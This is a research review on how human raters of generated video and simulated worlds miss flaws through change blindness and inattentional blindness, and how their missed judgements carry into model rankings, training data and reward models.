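# Perceptual limits of people who judge generated media and simulated worlds

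## What are people asked to judge, and what happens to their judgements?

A video generator produces moving images from a written prompt, a still picture or existing footage. A world model predicts how a scene will continue, often in response to what a user or a robot does in it, so it can serve as a simulator. The companies and laboratories that build these systems rely on raters, many of them paid freelancers, to compare clips, score them and flag mistakes. Developers use these judgements to rank the models and help train the next ones. Raters are also overseers when their judgements decide whether a system is released or changed.

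Raters have the ordinary limits of human vision, so they can miss an object that changes while something blocks the view, a large event they were not looking for, or a shadow that points the wrong way. A flaw is anything in generated output that departs from what the scene, the prompt or physical law requires, whether or not anyone notices it. A flaw is hidden if raters rarely notice it under the viewing conditions in use, and visible if they usually do. The same flaw may be hidden at full speed and visible in slow motion.

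### What the models produce

Most current generators work on compressed video. An encoder squeezes each training clip into a small array of numbers, the training software mixes random noise into that array, and a network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt, and a decoder turns the result into frames. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the training loss as the squared difference between the true noise and the network's estimate. No term in that loss represents objects or gravity, so the network learns about them only because doing so helps it predict the footage.

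Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, define a world model as a mapping from the current state and an action to a probability distribution over next states. They compare world models with traditional simulators and list the world models' usual failures: objects appear or vanish without cause, geometry drifts over long runs, collisions look wrong, and the same action has different results at different times. They attribute these failures to the models sampling from learned visual patterns instead of solving equations, as a physics engine would.

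Some world models take a fixed list of actions in advance, while interactive ones accept new commands as the scene unfolds. In Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, a current interactive model, a text description or an image sets the scene, and the user then moves the camera, adds characters or changes the weather with live prompts. The company lists filmmaking, interactive learning, spatial design, play and the training of software agents as possible uses. It warns that a session lasts around a minute and that object permanence can drift, more noticeably the longer the simulation runs.

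In robotics, generated output is also used to train and test policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained world models on recordings of a two-armed robot, with about 600 episodes for each real task. People then steered the simulated robot to record demonstrations, and the researchers used 100 of these per task to train policies. One policy type scored 87.9% when trained only on simulated data and 90.3% when trained only on real data. The researchers call the two sources comparable, though another policy type scored 73.1% with simulated data and 88.8% with real data. When the team tested policies inside the simulator, the scores closely tracked real scores but were slightly higher on three of four tasks. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the language model GPT-4o did the scoring,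 and the correlation between simulated and real results across eight policies was 0.989.

A robot trial can be checked by its outcome, such as whether a mug ends up on a plate, regardless of whether the video looked right to anyone. Film shots and games have no such check, so people have to judge them.

### Real, possible or better

Raters get three tasks that are easy to confuse. They may be asked to judge whether a clip is real or generated (authenticity), whether what it shows could happen (plausibility), or which of two clips is better (preference).

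A generated clip might show a waiter pouring coffee into a blue mug. A passing customer's sleeve covers the mug for half a second. When the sleeve moves away, the mug is green, and the coffee is still pouring into it without a splash.

A rater who misses the change will probably call the clip possible, and may well call it real. A rater who catches it may reveal the flaw only when asked whether the event could happen. The rater would then say no, since nobody can swap a mug under a running stream in half a second. If asked whether the clip is real footage, the same rater might say yes, because a film editor could have joined two takes behind the sleeve, and mismatches of that sort turn up in real films. Many people would also call it better than a second clip in which the mug stays blue but the waiter's face is a smear.

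*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of physical realism, separates authenticity from plausibility on similar grounds. A synthetic clip can obey physics throughout, while real footage played backwards can show water refreezing into ice. Being able to spot fakes is weak evidence of being able to spot impossible events, because a viewer may recognise a generated clip by its waxy skin textures without looking at how objects in it behave.

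Preference is even further from flaw detection. It has no correct answer in the way the other two tasks do, and a flaw affects which clip people prefer only if it differs between the clips and outweighs their other differences. For example, if the mug turns green in both clips, the preference gives no information about that flaw.

The mug also illustrates Wu and colleagues' formal distinction between temporal coherence and world consistency. A clip is temporally coherent if every pair of neighbouring frames differs by less than some tolerance. It is world-consistent if at least one permissible history of the world, filmed from some sequence of camera positions, could have produced all of its frames. Neither property implies the other. The mug clip can be temporally coherent even though no permissible history could have produced it, and an ordinary cut between two cameras breaks temporal coherence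 without making the clip world-inconsistent. Viewers can check coherence just by watching the frames go by, but they have to remember the mug to check consistency.

### Where a rating goes

Suppose the rater misses the green mug and prefers that clip. The verdict can end up in several places.

A judgement may go straight into a ranking. *Avatar V* (2026), a technical report on a generator of talking avatars, describes a platform with more than a hundred freelance annotators working at once. In blind, side-by-side tests, they compare new versions of the model with older ones and with competitors' systems, and the resulting win rates guide release decisions. Some evaluations allow ties. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) uses a Good–Same–Bad protocol so that raters don't have to pick a winner when the difference is subtle. This is a sensible way to reduce noise,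 but if two clips differ only in a flaw that raters miss, the clips are recorded as "same". Other benchmarks count flaws instead of preferences. Physion-Eval, for example, ranks generators by the share of clips in which experts found a physical glitch.

Ratings also shape the training data. The *Avatar V* annotators flag subtle defects that automatic filters miss, such as deformed teeth, asymmetric blinking and a face that slowly becomes someone else's. The company uses these flags to help clean its footage and build new detectors. If the annotators also miss a defect, it stays in the footage and the next model learns from it. Larger datasets contain too much video for people to watch it all. Koala-36M, a dataset of 36 million clips that Wu and colleagues list, was filtered with a computed "training suitability" score.

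The use with the longest reach is the reward model, a model that learns to predict human ratings so that it can score output during training. It starts from pairs of clips with a human choice attached. The model gives each clip a number *r*, and in the standard formulation the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances match the recorded choices. The generator then produces clips, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring clips more likely. If two clips differ only in a flaw that raters cannot see, raters choose each clip equally often. The best fit is then r(A) = r(B), so the flaw does not lower a clip's score.

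The questions developers ask also matter. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* uses preference data on how videos look, how single images look, and how well each matches its prompt. None of the four rewards derived from these data directly concerns physics or whether an object remains the same object throughout a video.

A reward model can also miss flaws that its raters would have caught. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests nine reward models on pairs of clips in which the researchers made one clip worse in a known way. For two defects that involve reused frames, the median reward model picked the right clip 39.8% and 47.7% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. People scored 93% and 100% on the same pairs. With 45 pairs per defect, these figures are imprecise, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. Training can therefore fail to penalise a flaw that people can see.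 Such flaws need a different remedy from those that people miss, because a better reward model could learn to detect them from existing human judgements.

Human ratings also serve as the standard for automatic metrics. *RewardVerse* (2026) checks the scores of a video reward model against human ratings on 16 dimensions of quality and against a benchmark of more than 26,500 pairs that people had compared, then uses the model as a training reward. This check is reasonable as long as the raters are right, but if they miss an error, a metric that catches it appears to disagree with them, and its measured accuracy falls. Wu and colleagues point out more generally that learned evaluators inherit the coverage and biases of their annotations.

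### Missing a flaw and declining to report it

The hit rate measures how often a rater catches flaws, as the share of flawed clips that the rater flags. A rater who flags every clip has a hit rate of 100%, so the hit rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, which is the share of clips without flaws that the rater wrongly flags.

The table shows two invented raters who each watch 100 clips with flaws and 100 without. Rater A then repeats the task with a new instruction to flag anything doubtful.

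| Rater | Flawed clips flagged | Sound clips flagged | d′ | c | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 2.05 | 1.03 | 0.48 |
| B | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| A, told to flag anything doubtful | 85 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 2.07 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The columns on the right come from signal detection theory, which treats each decision as a comparison between noisy evidence and a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart flawed and sound clips lie in the observer's evidence. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer demands before flagging. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false alarm rate,

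d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. For Rater A's first session, d′ = 0 − (−2.05) = 2.05 and c = −½(0 − 2.05) = 1.03. A positive c means caution, and zero means no leaning either way. The formulas assume that the evidence from flawed clips and from sound clips follows two bell curves of equal width.

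A and B have the same hit rate, so an evaluator who recorded only hits would treat them alike. But A can tell the clips apart well and reports a flaw only when nearly certain, while B can barely tell them apart. A change of instruction recovers 35 of A's 50 missed flaws and adds 13 false alarms, but no instruction will let B catch that many more flaws with so few extra false alarms.

Real observers do behave like A. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) examines people who fail to report a visible but unexpected object while they attend to something else. In one experiment, 71% of people shown such an object said they noticed something unusual, as did 7.2% of those shown nothing extra. These figures give c = 0.45, a clear lean towards "no". They also give a d′ of about 2.0, and an observer with that sensitivity and a neutral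 criterion would have reported the object about 84% of the time. The paper suggests several motives for caution. People may doubt that what they saw counts as unusual, or worry that reporting it would suggest they had neglected their assigned task. A rater who must explain every flag in writing may have a similar motive.

Youden's J is a simpler measure, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. A J of 0 means the judgements carry no information, and a J of 1 means they are perfect. Zhang and colleagues use it to compare real clips with glitched ones. They subtract the share of glitched clips that viewers call realistic from the share of real clips they call realistic, which gives the same number. J does not assume bell curves, but it changes with the criterion, as Rater A's rise from 0.48 to 0.70 shows. Zhang and colleagues told viewers to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear glitch,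 which discourages viewers from reporting glitches they are unsure about. A low J from such a study therefore does not necessarily mean that viewers are poor at seeing glitches.

Asking raters to choose between a flawed clip and a matching clip without the flaw removes most of this difficulty, because they must pick one however cautious they are. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, A would choose correctly about 93 times in 100 and B about 57. However, ordinary preference data rarely come in such matched pairs, and a false alarm rate cannot be calculated from an evaluation that contains no clips known to be free of flaws.

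How much do missed flaws distort an evaluation, and can they change which model ranks first or only make every model look better than it is? Training a generator on human ratings rewards it for removing the flaws that raters penalise, but not the ones they overlook. What does such training select for in the long run?

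## Which changes, object swaps and continuity errors go unnoticed?

Both questions depend on which flaws people miss. Some of the best-studied examples are changes, such as a scarf that vanishes between two shots or a mug that changes colour while hidden behind a sleeve. Psychologists call the failure to notice such changes change blindness. It typically happens when a cut, a blink, an eye movement or an obstruction masks the moment of change. The experiments below used photographs, simple displays, films and live conversations, none of them made by a generator, so they show what viewers miss but not how often generators produce each kind of change.

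### The signal that gives a change away

When a lamp vanishes from an otherwise still picture, the light reaching one small patch of the retina changes abruptly. The visual system registers a flicker of motion there, called a transient, which draws attention to the spot. The viewer can therefore notice the change without remembering the room well.

The flicker caused by a change draws attention only if it stands out. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, masked it with a blank screen. They showed a photograph for 240 milliseconds, a grey field for 80, the same photograph again and another grey field, then did the same with an altered version, and repeated the cycle for up to a minute. Each blank makes the whole picture flicker, so the flicker at the changed spot is one among many. The alterations were large, with an object disappearing, shifting by a few degrees or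 switching between blue and red. Ten people took part in each experiment, with 48 scenes, and all of them knew they were looking for a change.

To test whether it mattered what changed, the researchers asked five other people to describe each scene. They counted an object as central if at least three people mentioned it and as marginal if nobody did. Observers took an average of 4.7 seconds to find a central change and 10.9 seconds to find a marginal one, although the marginal changes covered over 20% more area. A few changes took some observers more than 50 seconds. Without the blanks, the average fell to 0.9 seconds, with no significant difference between central and marginal objects.

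In a second experiment, each version of the picture stayed up for 560 milliseconds without interruption instead of 240, and response times barely changed, so the difficulty is probably not a lack of time to memorise the picture. In a third experiment, people found the change much faster when a word naming the changed part appeared before the trial, which shows that the flicker had not made objects too hard to see. Rensink and colleagues concluded that people perceive a change only in an object that has their focused attention. Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, attributes part of the difficulty to the limits of peripheral vision.

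Observers in flicker experiments eventually found nearly every change, but they had up to a minute and dozens of repetitions, which a rater watching a short clip once does not have. According to *Change blindness*, a review of the early research by Simons and Levin (1997), people caught almost none of the changes on the first cycle.

Eye movements can hide the signal too, as a blank screen does. People make three or four a second, and each one smears the image across the retina. Simons and Levin describe an experiment in which people studied photographs for a memory test, knowing that something might change, while a computer altered the pictures during their eye movements. Nobody noticed two men exchanging hats of different colours. Only half noticed two people exchanging heads, and overall the observers missed nearly 70% of the changes. Blinks have a similar effect.

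A blank screen or a blink hides the change as well as distracting from it. To separate the two effects, other researchers left the picture on screen and scattered a few patches of dots over it at the moment of change, like mud hitting a windscreen, without covering the changed object. People found the changes somewhat faster than with blanks, but it still took time and effort. So people can miss a change in full view because something else moves at the same instant. In a generated clip, a burst of sparks or a splash of water might distract viewers from a change in the same way.

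### Swaps behind cuts and doors

A film cut replaces the whole image, so it produces transients everywhere. It can also introduce a continuity error, a mismatch in objects, positions or order between one shot or moment and the next. For *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures*, Levin and Simons (1997) filmed two women talking across a dinner table and planted errors at the cuts. Tim Smith, a psychologist who studies film viewing, describes the result in *Watching you watch THERE WILL BE BLOOD*. The clip held nine errors, including a scarf that disappeared, plates that changed colour and hands that moved. The researchers told viewers to pay close attention but didn't mention errors. Afterwards, one viewer reported a vague sense that the actors' posture had changed, and the others reported nothing. When the viewers watched again and were told to look for changes, they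 found two of the nine on average.

In *Change Detection Blindness in Moving Visual Scenes*, a student project by Coppola, DeMair and colleagues, viewers noticed 1 of 90 changes on the first viewing and 20 of 90 on the second. The second score is still low, given that they had already seen the clip and knew to look for changes.

In a second set of films, Levin and Simons replaced the only actor partway through. A man gets up to answer a telephone, the camera angle changes in mid-action, and a different man in different clothes picks up the receiver. Of 40 viewers, 67% did not report the switch, though they could describe the action accurately. Viewers had little trouble detecting the switch in these films when the researchers told them to look for one and mixed in films without a switch.

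A warning nearly eliminated missed changes in the actor films but reduced them only a little in the dinner-table scene, probably because warned viewers of the actor films knew the one thing to check. In the dinner-table scene anything could change, so viewers had to guess which details to memorise before each cut. The effect of the cue word in the flicker experiments supports this explanation. Together, these results suggest that telling raters to "look for inconsistencies" helps much less than telling them to check whether the actor stays the same person.

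Coppola and colleagues made a film with ten object changes and an actor swap, and showed it to twenty people. On first viewing, those with no instructions noticed 16% of the changes and those told to look for them noticed 22%. After a second viewing, when everyone was looking for changes, both groups had found about half. Every viewer noticed a picture that had turned upside down, but only 15% noticed a lowered window shade, and nobody noticed when a similar-looking actor replaced the original one. The sample was tiny and the testing was informal (some people watched in a cafeteria). Few experiments of this kind report how often viewers describe changes that never happened. In this one, 60% of the uninstructed viewers and 30% of the instructed ones did so after the first viewing.

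A viewer in front of a screen is passive, so Simons and Levin tested the swap in person on a university campus. An experimenter with a map stopped a pedestrian and asked for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between them. While the door blocked the pedestrian's view for about a second, the experimenter changed places with one of the carriers, who went on asking for directions. The two men differed in height, clothing and voice, yet only 7 of 15 pedestrians reported the change. Those 7 were all students of about the experimenters' age, younger than the other 8.

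The researchers suspected that the older pedestrians had categorized the stranger as a student and paid no attention to other details. They repeated the experiment on twelve students, with the same two men dressed as construction workers. Four students noticed the swap. One who missed it said she had seen him only as a construction worker. The groups of 15 and 12 are too small to give precise rates, but the second experiment tested a prediction that could have failed, and the result went in the predicted direction.

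Simons and Levin take these findings to mean that people keep the gist of a scene from one view to the next but lose most of the detail, so they miss changes that don't affect the gist. They remark that everybody would notice if a skunk replaced one of the actors. They also cite experiments with arrays of five objects, in which people looking for changes still missed one object replacing another or two objects trading places. Changes in the layout, such as an object moving to an empty spot, were easier to notice.

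By this reasoning, the mug that turns from blue to green behind a sleeve should be very easy to miss, because it remains a mug, stays in place, and changes while the sleeve covers it. Even a viewer who is looking straight at the mug may miss the change. Simons and Ambinder (2005) conclude from the research that attention may be necessary for detecting a change but may not be sufficient, since people miss changes to the actor they are watching. The viewer also has to encode the feature that changes, in this case the mug's color.

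### Cuts and jumps in time

Viewers can miss a cut even when spotting cuts is their only task. Smith and Henderson (2008), in *Edit Blindness*, asked people to watch excerpts from feature films and press a button at every edit. The viewers missed about a quarter of the edits that joined two views of the same scene, and about a third of those that coincided with a sudden onset of movement, even though the picture changes completely at such edits. Edits that followed film-makers' rules for joining shots smoothly were harder to detect. A video generator trained on edited film could learn to follow these rules.

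Viewers also tolerate timing errors. Drew and Soto-Faraco (2024), in *Perceptual oddities*, describe an experiment in which cuts either repeated or skipped 400 milliseconds of an action. Neither error affected how continuous people judged the film to be, unless the researchers had told them to scrutinise the edits.

Upadhyayula and Henderson (2023), in *Spatiotemporal jump detection during continuous film viewing*, tested whether viewers notice jumps in time when a film has no visible cuts. They used silent clips, about a minute long, from *1917*, which has no visible edits. Several copies of each clip played in parallel, some ahead of others, with only one visible. Every few seconds, when an eye tracker detected a fast eye movement, the computer switched copies before the eye landed. The film jumped forwards or backwards by half a second or a second in the first experiment, and by one or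 two seconds in the second. The viewers (30 in the first experiment, 29 in the second) knew that there would be jumps and pressed a button when they noticed one.

Participants detected 67% of forward jumps in the first experiment and 73% in the second, compared with 77% and 89% of backward jumps. (The paper's discussion rounds these four figures to 65%, 75%, 75% and 90%.) Detection was almost the same for forward jumps of one second (73%) and two seconds (74%). The researchers discarded 28% of the data in the first experiment and 54% in the second, where the main reason was that the tracker had recorded blinks as eye movements. Still, forward jumps were harder to detect in both experiments.

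Viewers miss forward jumps more often than backward ones, perhaps partly because a backward jump repeats something they remember just seeing. Expectation may also matter, since a forward jump takes the scene where it was already going. Upadhyayula and Henderson used software to compare the pattern of motion in the frames before and after each jump, and found that people noticed fewer forward jumps when the two patterns were more alike. If people watch generated clips in the same way, raters should overlook a missing second of action more often than a repeated one.

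Viewers may have missed some jumps because they were cautious about responding, rather than because they couldn't see them. In the first experiment, they caught about 72% of all jumps and pressed the button after only 0.2% of the control eye movements, when the film had not jumped. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.5 and a very cautious criterion (c) of about 1.15. With a neutral criterion, the same viewers would have caught about 96% of jumps, which would mean that most of the misses came from caution. But this calculation assumes that every jump gives the viewer at least some evidence. If some jumps give none, a lower threshold would add false alarms without helping viewers detect those jumps. These data are not enough to tell whether such jumps exist.

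Several raters may all miss the same error because they tend to look at the same place. Smith recorded the eye movements of eleven adults watching a long, unedited take in *There Will Be Blood*, and most of the time they were looking at the same spot, usually the face of whoever was speaking. His larger project found that these moments of shared gaze tend to follow a point of motion in an otherwise static scene. The film-maker Edward Dmytryk, quoted by Simons and Levin, estimated that a viewer watching an actor's eyes will overlook a mismatched arm or hand nine times in ten. If ten raters are all watching the eyes, their judgments of the hand are far from independent, and averaging them will not reveal the error.

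### Slow changes and moving objects

Some changes go unnoticed even without a mask. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) dissolved one photograph into another over 12 seconds, so that a chimney faded from a roof or an object gradually changed colour. There was no abrupt signal, but anyone looking at the right place could see the change happening. A comparison group saw the first photograph for about 11 seconds, a blank for a quarter of a second, and then the altered photograph. Everyone in both groups was searching for the change and had to click on it.

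When one photograph replaced the other with no blank between them, nine people found 97% of the added or deleted objects and 92% of the colour changes. People found 64% of the objects with the slow dissolve and 57% with the blank, a difference that could be chance. Colour changes were harder to find with the dissolve (31%) than with the blank (41%). The size of the changed area did not predict whether people noticed the change.

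These figures flatter the viewers, because some clicks were lucky. The researchers had a further group look at a single picture and guess what might change, and they guessed right for 16% of the objects and 20% of the colours. If people who saw nothing in the main experiment guessed equally well, the share who really saw the change is

(share correct − share guessed) / (1 − share guessed).

The corrected detection rate is (0.31 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 14%, for slow colour changes and about 26% for colour changes across a blank. The correction is crude, but it suggests that people missed roughly six in seven slow colour changes even though they were searching for them.

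Simons and colleagues suggest why viewers missed colour changes more often than object changes in the dissolve. A half-faded chimney looks wrong because it is transparent, whereas a car halfway between red and orange looks normal. The picture is plausible at every instant of a colour change, so viewers can detect the change only by comparing the picture with an earlier one. Generated videos and simulated worlds can drift in the same way, for instance when a jacket or a face shifts a little with each frame. *A novel semi automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* notes that researchers have paid less attention to gradual change than to sudden change.

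Movement can hide even rapid changes. Suchow and Alvarez (2011), in *Motion Silences Awareness of Visual Change*, showed people a ring of dots that kept changing colour. The changes were obvious while the ring was still, but when it rotated, the dots seemed to stop changing, although they were changing as fast as before. The same happened with changes in brightness, size and shape. The illusion persists even when people attend to the dots and know that they are changing. A proposed explanation is that each change detector responds to only one small region, and a fast-moving dot crosses that region too quickly for the detector to register much change. These results can't be used to estimate detection rates for natural video, but they are a reason to distrust judgements about the colour or shape of something moving fast, such as a running figure's shirt.

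### What a confident rater knows

Levin, Momen and colleagues (2000) found that people overestimate how many changes they would notice, and named this error "change blindness blindness". A later paper, *Change blindness blindness*, found that people who were not looking for changes missed more than people who were, especially in complex scenes. But participants asked to predict performance expected both groups to do equally well.

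Most raters who compare clips for overall quality are like the people who were not looking for changes. They are busy checking the prompt, judging the style and choosing between clips, and nobody has told them that objects such as plates may change colour. A rater may sincerely say "I'm sure I would have seen it", but this is weak evidence, because missing a change feels the same as seeing no change.

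Evaluators can rely on careful raters much more when they report a flaw than when they report none. If eye movements with and without a jump had been equally common in the first jump experiment, there would have been a jump more than 99 times in 100 when a viewer pressed the button, and about 22 times in 100 when the viewer did not. This does not hold for every group, as the imagined changes in the student experiment show.

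Overconfidence may also cause misses. Simons and colleagues speculate that people searching for a slow change trusted it to catch their eye and so made little effort to memorise the colours, while people who expected a blank knew they would have to remember them. One participant in a pilot study came up with a memory strategy on their own. They studied each picture, shut their eyes until the film was over, and compared the end with the beginning they remembered.

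### Retained but never compared

That strategy works only if the viewer retains some memory of the earlier picture. Rensink and colleagues held that new input overwrites whatever the viewer is not attending to. If that were always so, a viewer who missed a change could not recover it without a replay.

People can miss a change to an object and still remember the object. Hollingworth and Henderson (2002) found that people could tell an object they had looked at earlier in a scene from a similar one, even on a later memory test. Mitroff, Simons and Levin (2004) tested people on changes they had just missed and found that they retained information about both the old object and the new one. They had the information needed to detect the change but failed to compare the two objects. In *The relationship between change detection and recognition of centrally attended objects*, film viewers who had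 missed a change to a central object still did better than chance at recognising that object in almost all conditions.

Above-chance recognition is a weaker finding than it may sound, because a group can beat chance when only a minority of its members remember well. Some people counted as missing the change may also have half-noticed it and not said so. The evidence also concerns objects that people had looked at. Smith observes that someone who never looks at the plate cannot remember its colour, and so has nothing to compare later.

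People probably miss changes both because they fail to compare the two versions and because they lose their memory of the earlier one. Wright, Pellaers and deKergommeaux (2024), in *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes*, ran flicker experiments with plain coloured lines, which let them control the size of a change precisely. In the first, 44 students took an average of 2.68 seconds to find a line that turned by 90 degrees and 2.94 seconds to find one that turned by 45 degrees. A bigger difference makes the comparison easier, as the failure-to-compare account predicts. In a later experiment, people were slower when three features of a line changed one after another than when all three changed at once. This suggests that memories of the earlier versions had begun to fade, as the lost-memory account predicts.

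This difference determines whether questioning a rater after the clip can help. A rater who looked at the mug while it was blue may be able to say it was blue when asked, even after calling the clip flawless, but one who watched the waiter's face throughout probably cannot.

The rates below come from different tasks, so they compare better within a study than between studies.

| Change | What hid it | Were viewers looking for it? | Detected | Source |
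|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in a photograph | Repeated 80 ms blanks | Yes | Nearly all, after 4.7 s (central) or 10.9 s (marginal) | Rensink and colleagues |
| Various changes in photographs | Eye movement | Partly; they were studying for a memory test | About 30% | Simons and Levin |
| Nine continuity errors | Film cuts | No | 1 of 90 | Coppola and colleagues, on Levin and Simons |
| The same nine errors, second viewing | Film cuts | Yes | 20 of 90 | Coppola and colleagues, on Levin and Simons |
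| The only actor in a film | Film cut | No | 33% | Simons and Levin |
| Conversation partner | Door, about 1 s | No | 7 of 15; 4 of 12 when dressed as builders | Simons and Levin's campus experiments |
| Object added or deleted | Nothing; instant change | Yes | 97% | Simons and colleagues |
| Object added or deleted | 12 s dissolve | Yes | 64% | Simons and colleagues |
| Object added or deleted | 250 ms blank | Yes | 57% | Simons and colleagues |
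| Colour | Nothing; instant change | Yes | 92% | Simons and colleagues |
| Colour | 12 s dissolve | Yes | 31% | Simons and colleagues |
| Colour | 250 ms blank | Yes | 41% | Simons and colleagues |
| Edit within a scene | Continuity editing | Yes | About 75%; about 67% at a sudden onset of movement | Smith and Henderson |
| Film jumps forward 0.5–2 s | Eye movement | Yes | 67% and 73% | Upadhyayula and Henderson |
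| Film jumps back 0.5–2 s | Eye movement | Yes | 77% and 89% | Upadhyayula and Henderson |

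## What do people miss in plain view, and is the information lost?

Noticing a change requires a viewer to connect two moments, but people also fail to report things that stay in plain view for seconds, because they are attending to something else. This is called inattentional blindness. Researchers usually reserve the term for an object that is fully visible, that the viewer has no reason to expect, and that the viewer can overlook and still complete the task. An example that comes close to meeting all three conditions is a rater who is checking whether a clip contains everything in the prompt and overlooks a customer in the background walking through a closed glass door.

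### The gorilla experiment

In the 1970s the psychologist Ulric Neisser showed people two overlaid films of ball games and had them press a key whenever one team passed the ball. Partway through, a woman with an open umbrella crossed the screen for about four seconds. Only 6 of 28 viewers reported her, though people who watched without a task always did. Some psychologists were unconvinced because the overlaid figures were transparent and looked odd.

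Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, tested whether the odd look of Neisser's films, in which the figures were transparent, explained why viewers missed events in them. They filmed two teams of three, one in white shirts and one in black, each passing a basketball. After about 45 seconds, either a woman with an umbrella or a woman in a black gorilla suit walked through the game, taking 5 seconds to cross. Half the videos used transparent figures like Neisser's. In the other half, one camera filmed everyone together, so the figures looked solid. Viewers followed either the white or the black team and counted all its passes (the easy task) or kept separate counts of bounce passes and aerial passes (the hard task).

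The table gives the percentage of viewers who noticed the intruder, with 12 people in each cell.

| Video | White team, easy | Black team, easy | White team, hard | Black team, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent, umbrella | 58 | 92 | 33 | 42 |
| Transparent, gorilla | 8 | 67 | 8 | 25 |
| Ordinary, umbrella | 100 | 58 | 83 | 58 |
| Ordinary, gorilla | 42 | 83 | 50 | 58 |

Overall, 46% of the 192 viewers missed the intruder, which was either a gorilla or a person with an open umbrella. The sceptics were only partly right, because although 58% missed it in the transparent videos, 33% also missed it in the ordinary ones. In an extra test, half of the 12 additional viewers missed a gorilla that stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest during its 9 seconds on screen.

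Viewers who noticed the intruder were only slightly worse at counting than those who missed it; the correlation between noticing and counting errors averaged 0.15. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a rater who did the assigned task well would have noticed anything else.

### Experts at their own work

Counting passes is an arbitrary task, and students have no training in it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) gave radiologists a familiar task, searching chest CT scans for lung nodules, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last set. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the 24 radiologists missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 participants without medical training also missed it, but the groups were too small to show that the radiologists' expertise helped. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding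 and colleagues, 2024) reviews this experiment and 13 other papers.

Another experiment in the review used medically relevant abnormalities instead of a gorilla. Fifty radiologists searched scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the radiologists, 66% did not report the mass and 30% did not report the lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues caution that many medical studies do not strictly measure inattentional blindness, partly because doctors may expect other abnormalities. This distinction matters less for an evaluator, since the finding is missing from the report either way.

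*Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop* (Simons and Schlosser, 2017) tested whether people notice an object that is clearly relevant to their task. At a police academy in Illinois, 100 trainees and 75 experienced officers each approached a parked car to deal with a driver who had supposedly run a stop sign. A realistic pistol lay in full view on the passenger side of the dashboard, but 58% of the trainees and 33% of the officers didn't notice it. It made little difference whether the driver, played by an actor, was polite or hostile.

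The gap between the groups suggests that experience helps, although among the officers, years on patrol had almost no relation to noticing (r = 0.08). Simons and Schlosser suggest that officers may inspect a car more efficiently, or may know the procedure so well that they have attention to spare. The second explanation would also apply to anyone who no longer has to think about the rating form.

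Experience can also teach people what to ignore. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked fingerprint analysts and novices to judge whether pairs of prints matched. For some participants, the last pair included a print with a large gorilla blended into it, its outline formed by thickened ridges. Only 2 of 20 analysts noticed it, compared with 9 of 20 novices, even though analysts spent about twice as long on that pair and were far more accurate at matching. When the gorilla was small and at the edge of the print, 6 of 20 analysts and 4 of 20 novices noticed it, a difference that could easily be chance. Ridges thicken whenever a finger presses harder, so analysts learn to ignore the thickening. The large-gorilla result is fragile, because the difference disappears if only people who mentioned the gorilla before any follow-up question are counted. Still, experienced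 raters who have learned to ignore blur and compression marks may also ignore a flaw that looks like them.

### What makes the unexpected easier to notice

In the gorilla experiment, 64% of viewers given the easy task noticed the intruder, compared with 45% of those given the hard task. Most of that difference came from the transparent videos. In the ordinary videos, 71% and 62% noticed, a difference that could be due to chance.

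Hults and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which surgeons and surgical trainees watched a video of an operation. Some counted the movements of two instruments and others just watched. Of those counting, 8% noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 47% of those just watching. About 90% of both groups noticed a suture in the centre. A demanding task thus seems to distract people most from things at the edge of the picture, though the swab and the suture differed in more than position.

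People can look at an object and still miss it, as the radiologists did. Whether they notice it also depends on what they are looking for. Among people following the black team, 58% noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those following the white team. There was no such pattern for the pale umbrella woman. The effect was larger in an experiment by Nartker and colleagues, in which people counted the bounces of black or white squares. When an extra shape matched the squares they were following, 29% missed it, compared with 87% when it matched the squares they were ignoring.

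Familiarity often does little to help people notice something unexpected. *Are Familiar Objects More Likely to Be Noticed* (Ding, Simons and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments in which 1,700 people judged the lengths of two lines while an unexpected image flashed on the screen. About two-thirds noticed a simple drawn face, and about half noticed the same face upside down or scrambled. But people were little or no better at noticing their own country's flag or petrol company logo than a foreign one.

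People can also miss things that are relevant to their task. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, a review, describes people who looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive. One in ten failed to report a child running towards the road, and over half missed a person standing close to the road.

It is also hard to predict who will notice unexpected objects. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 74 samples that found little relation between noticing them and performance on the usual tests of cognitive ability. These tests do predict how well people divide their attention between things they know about, so they may still help in choosing raters who have a list of flaws to check.

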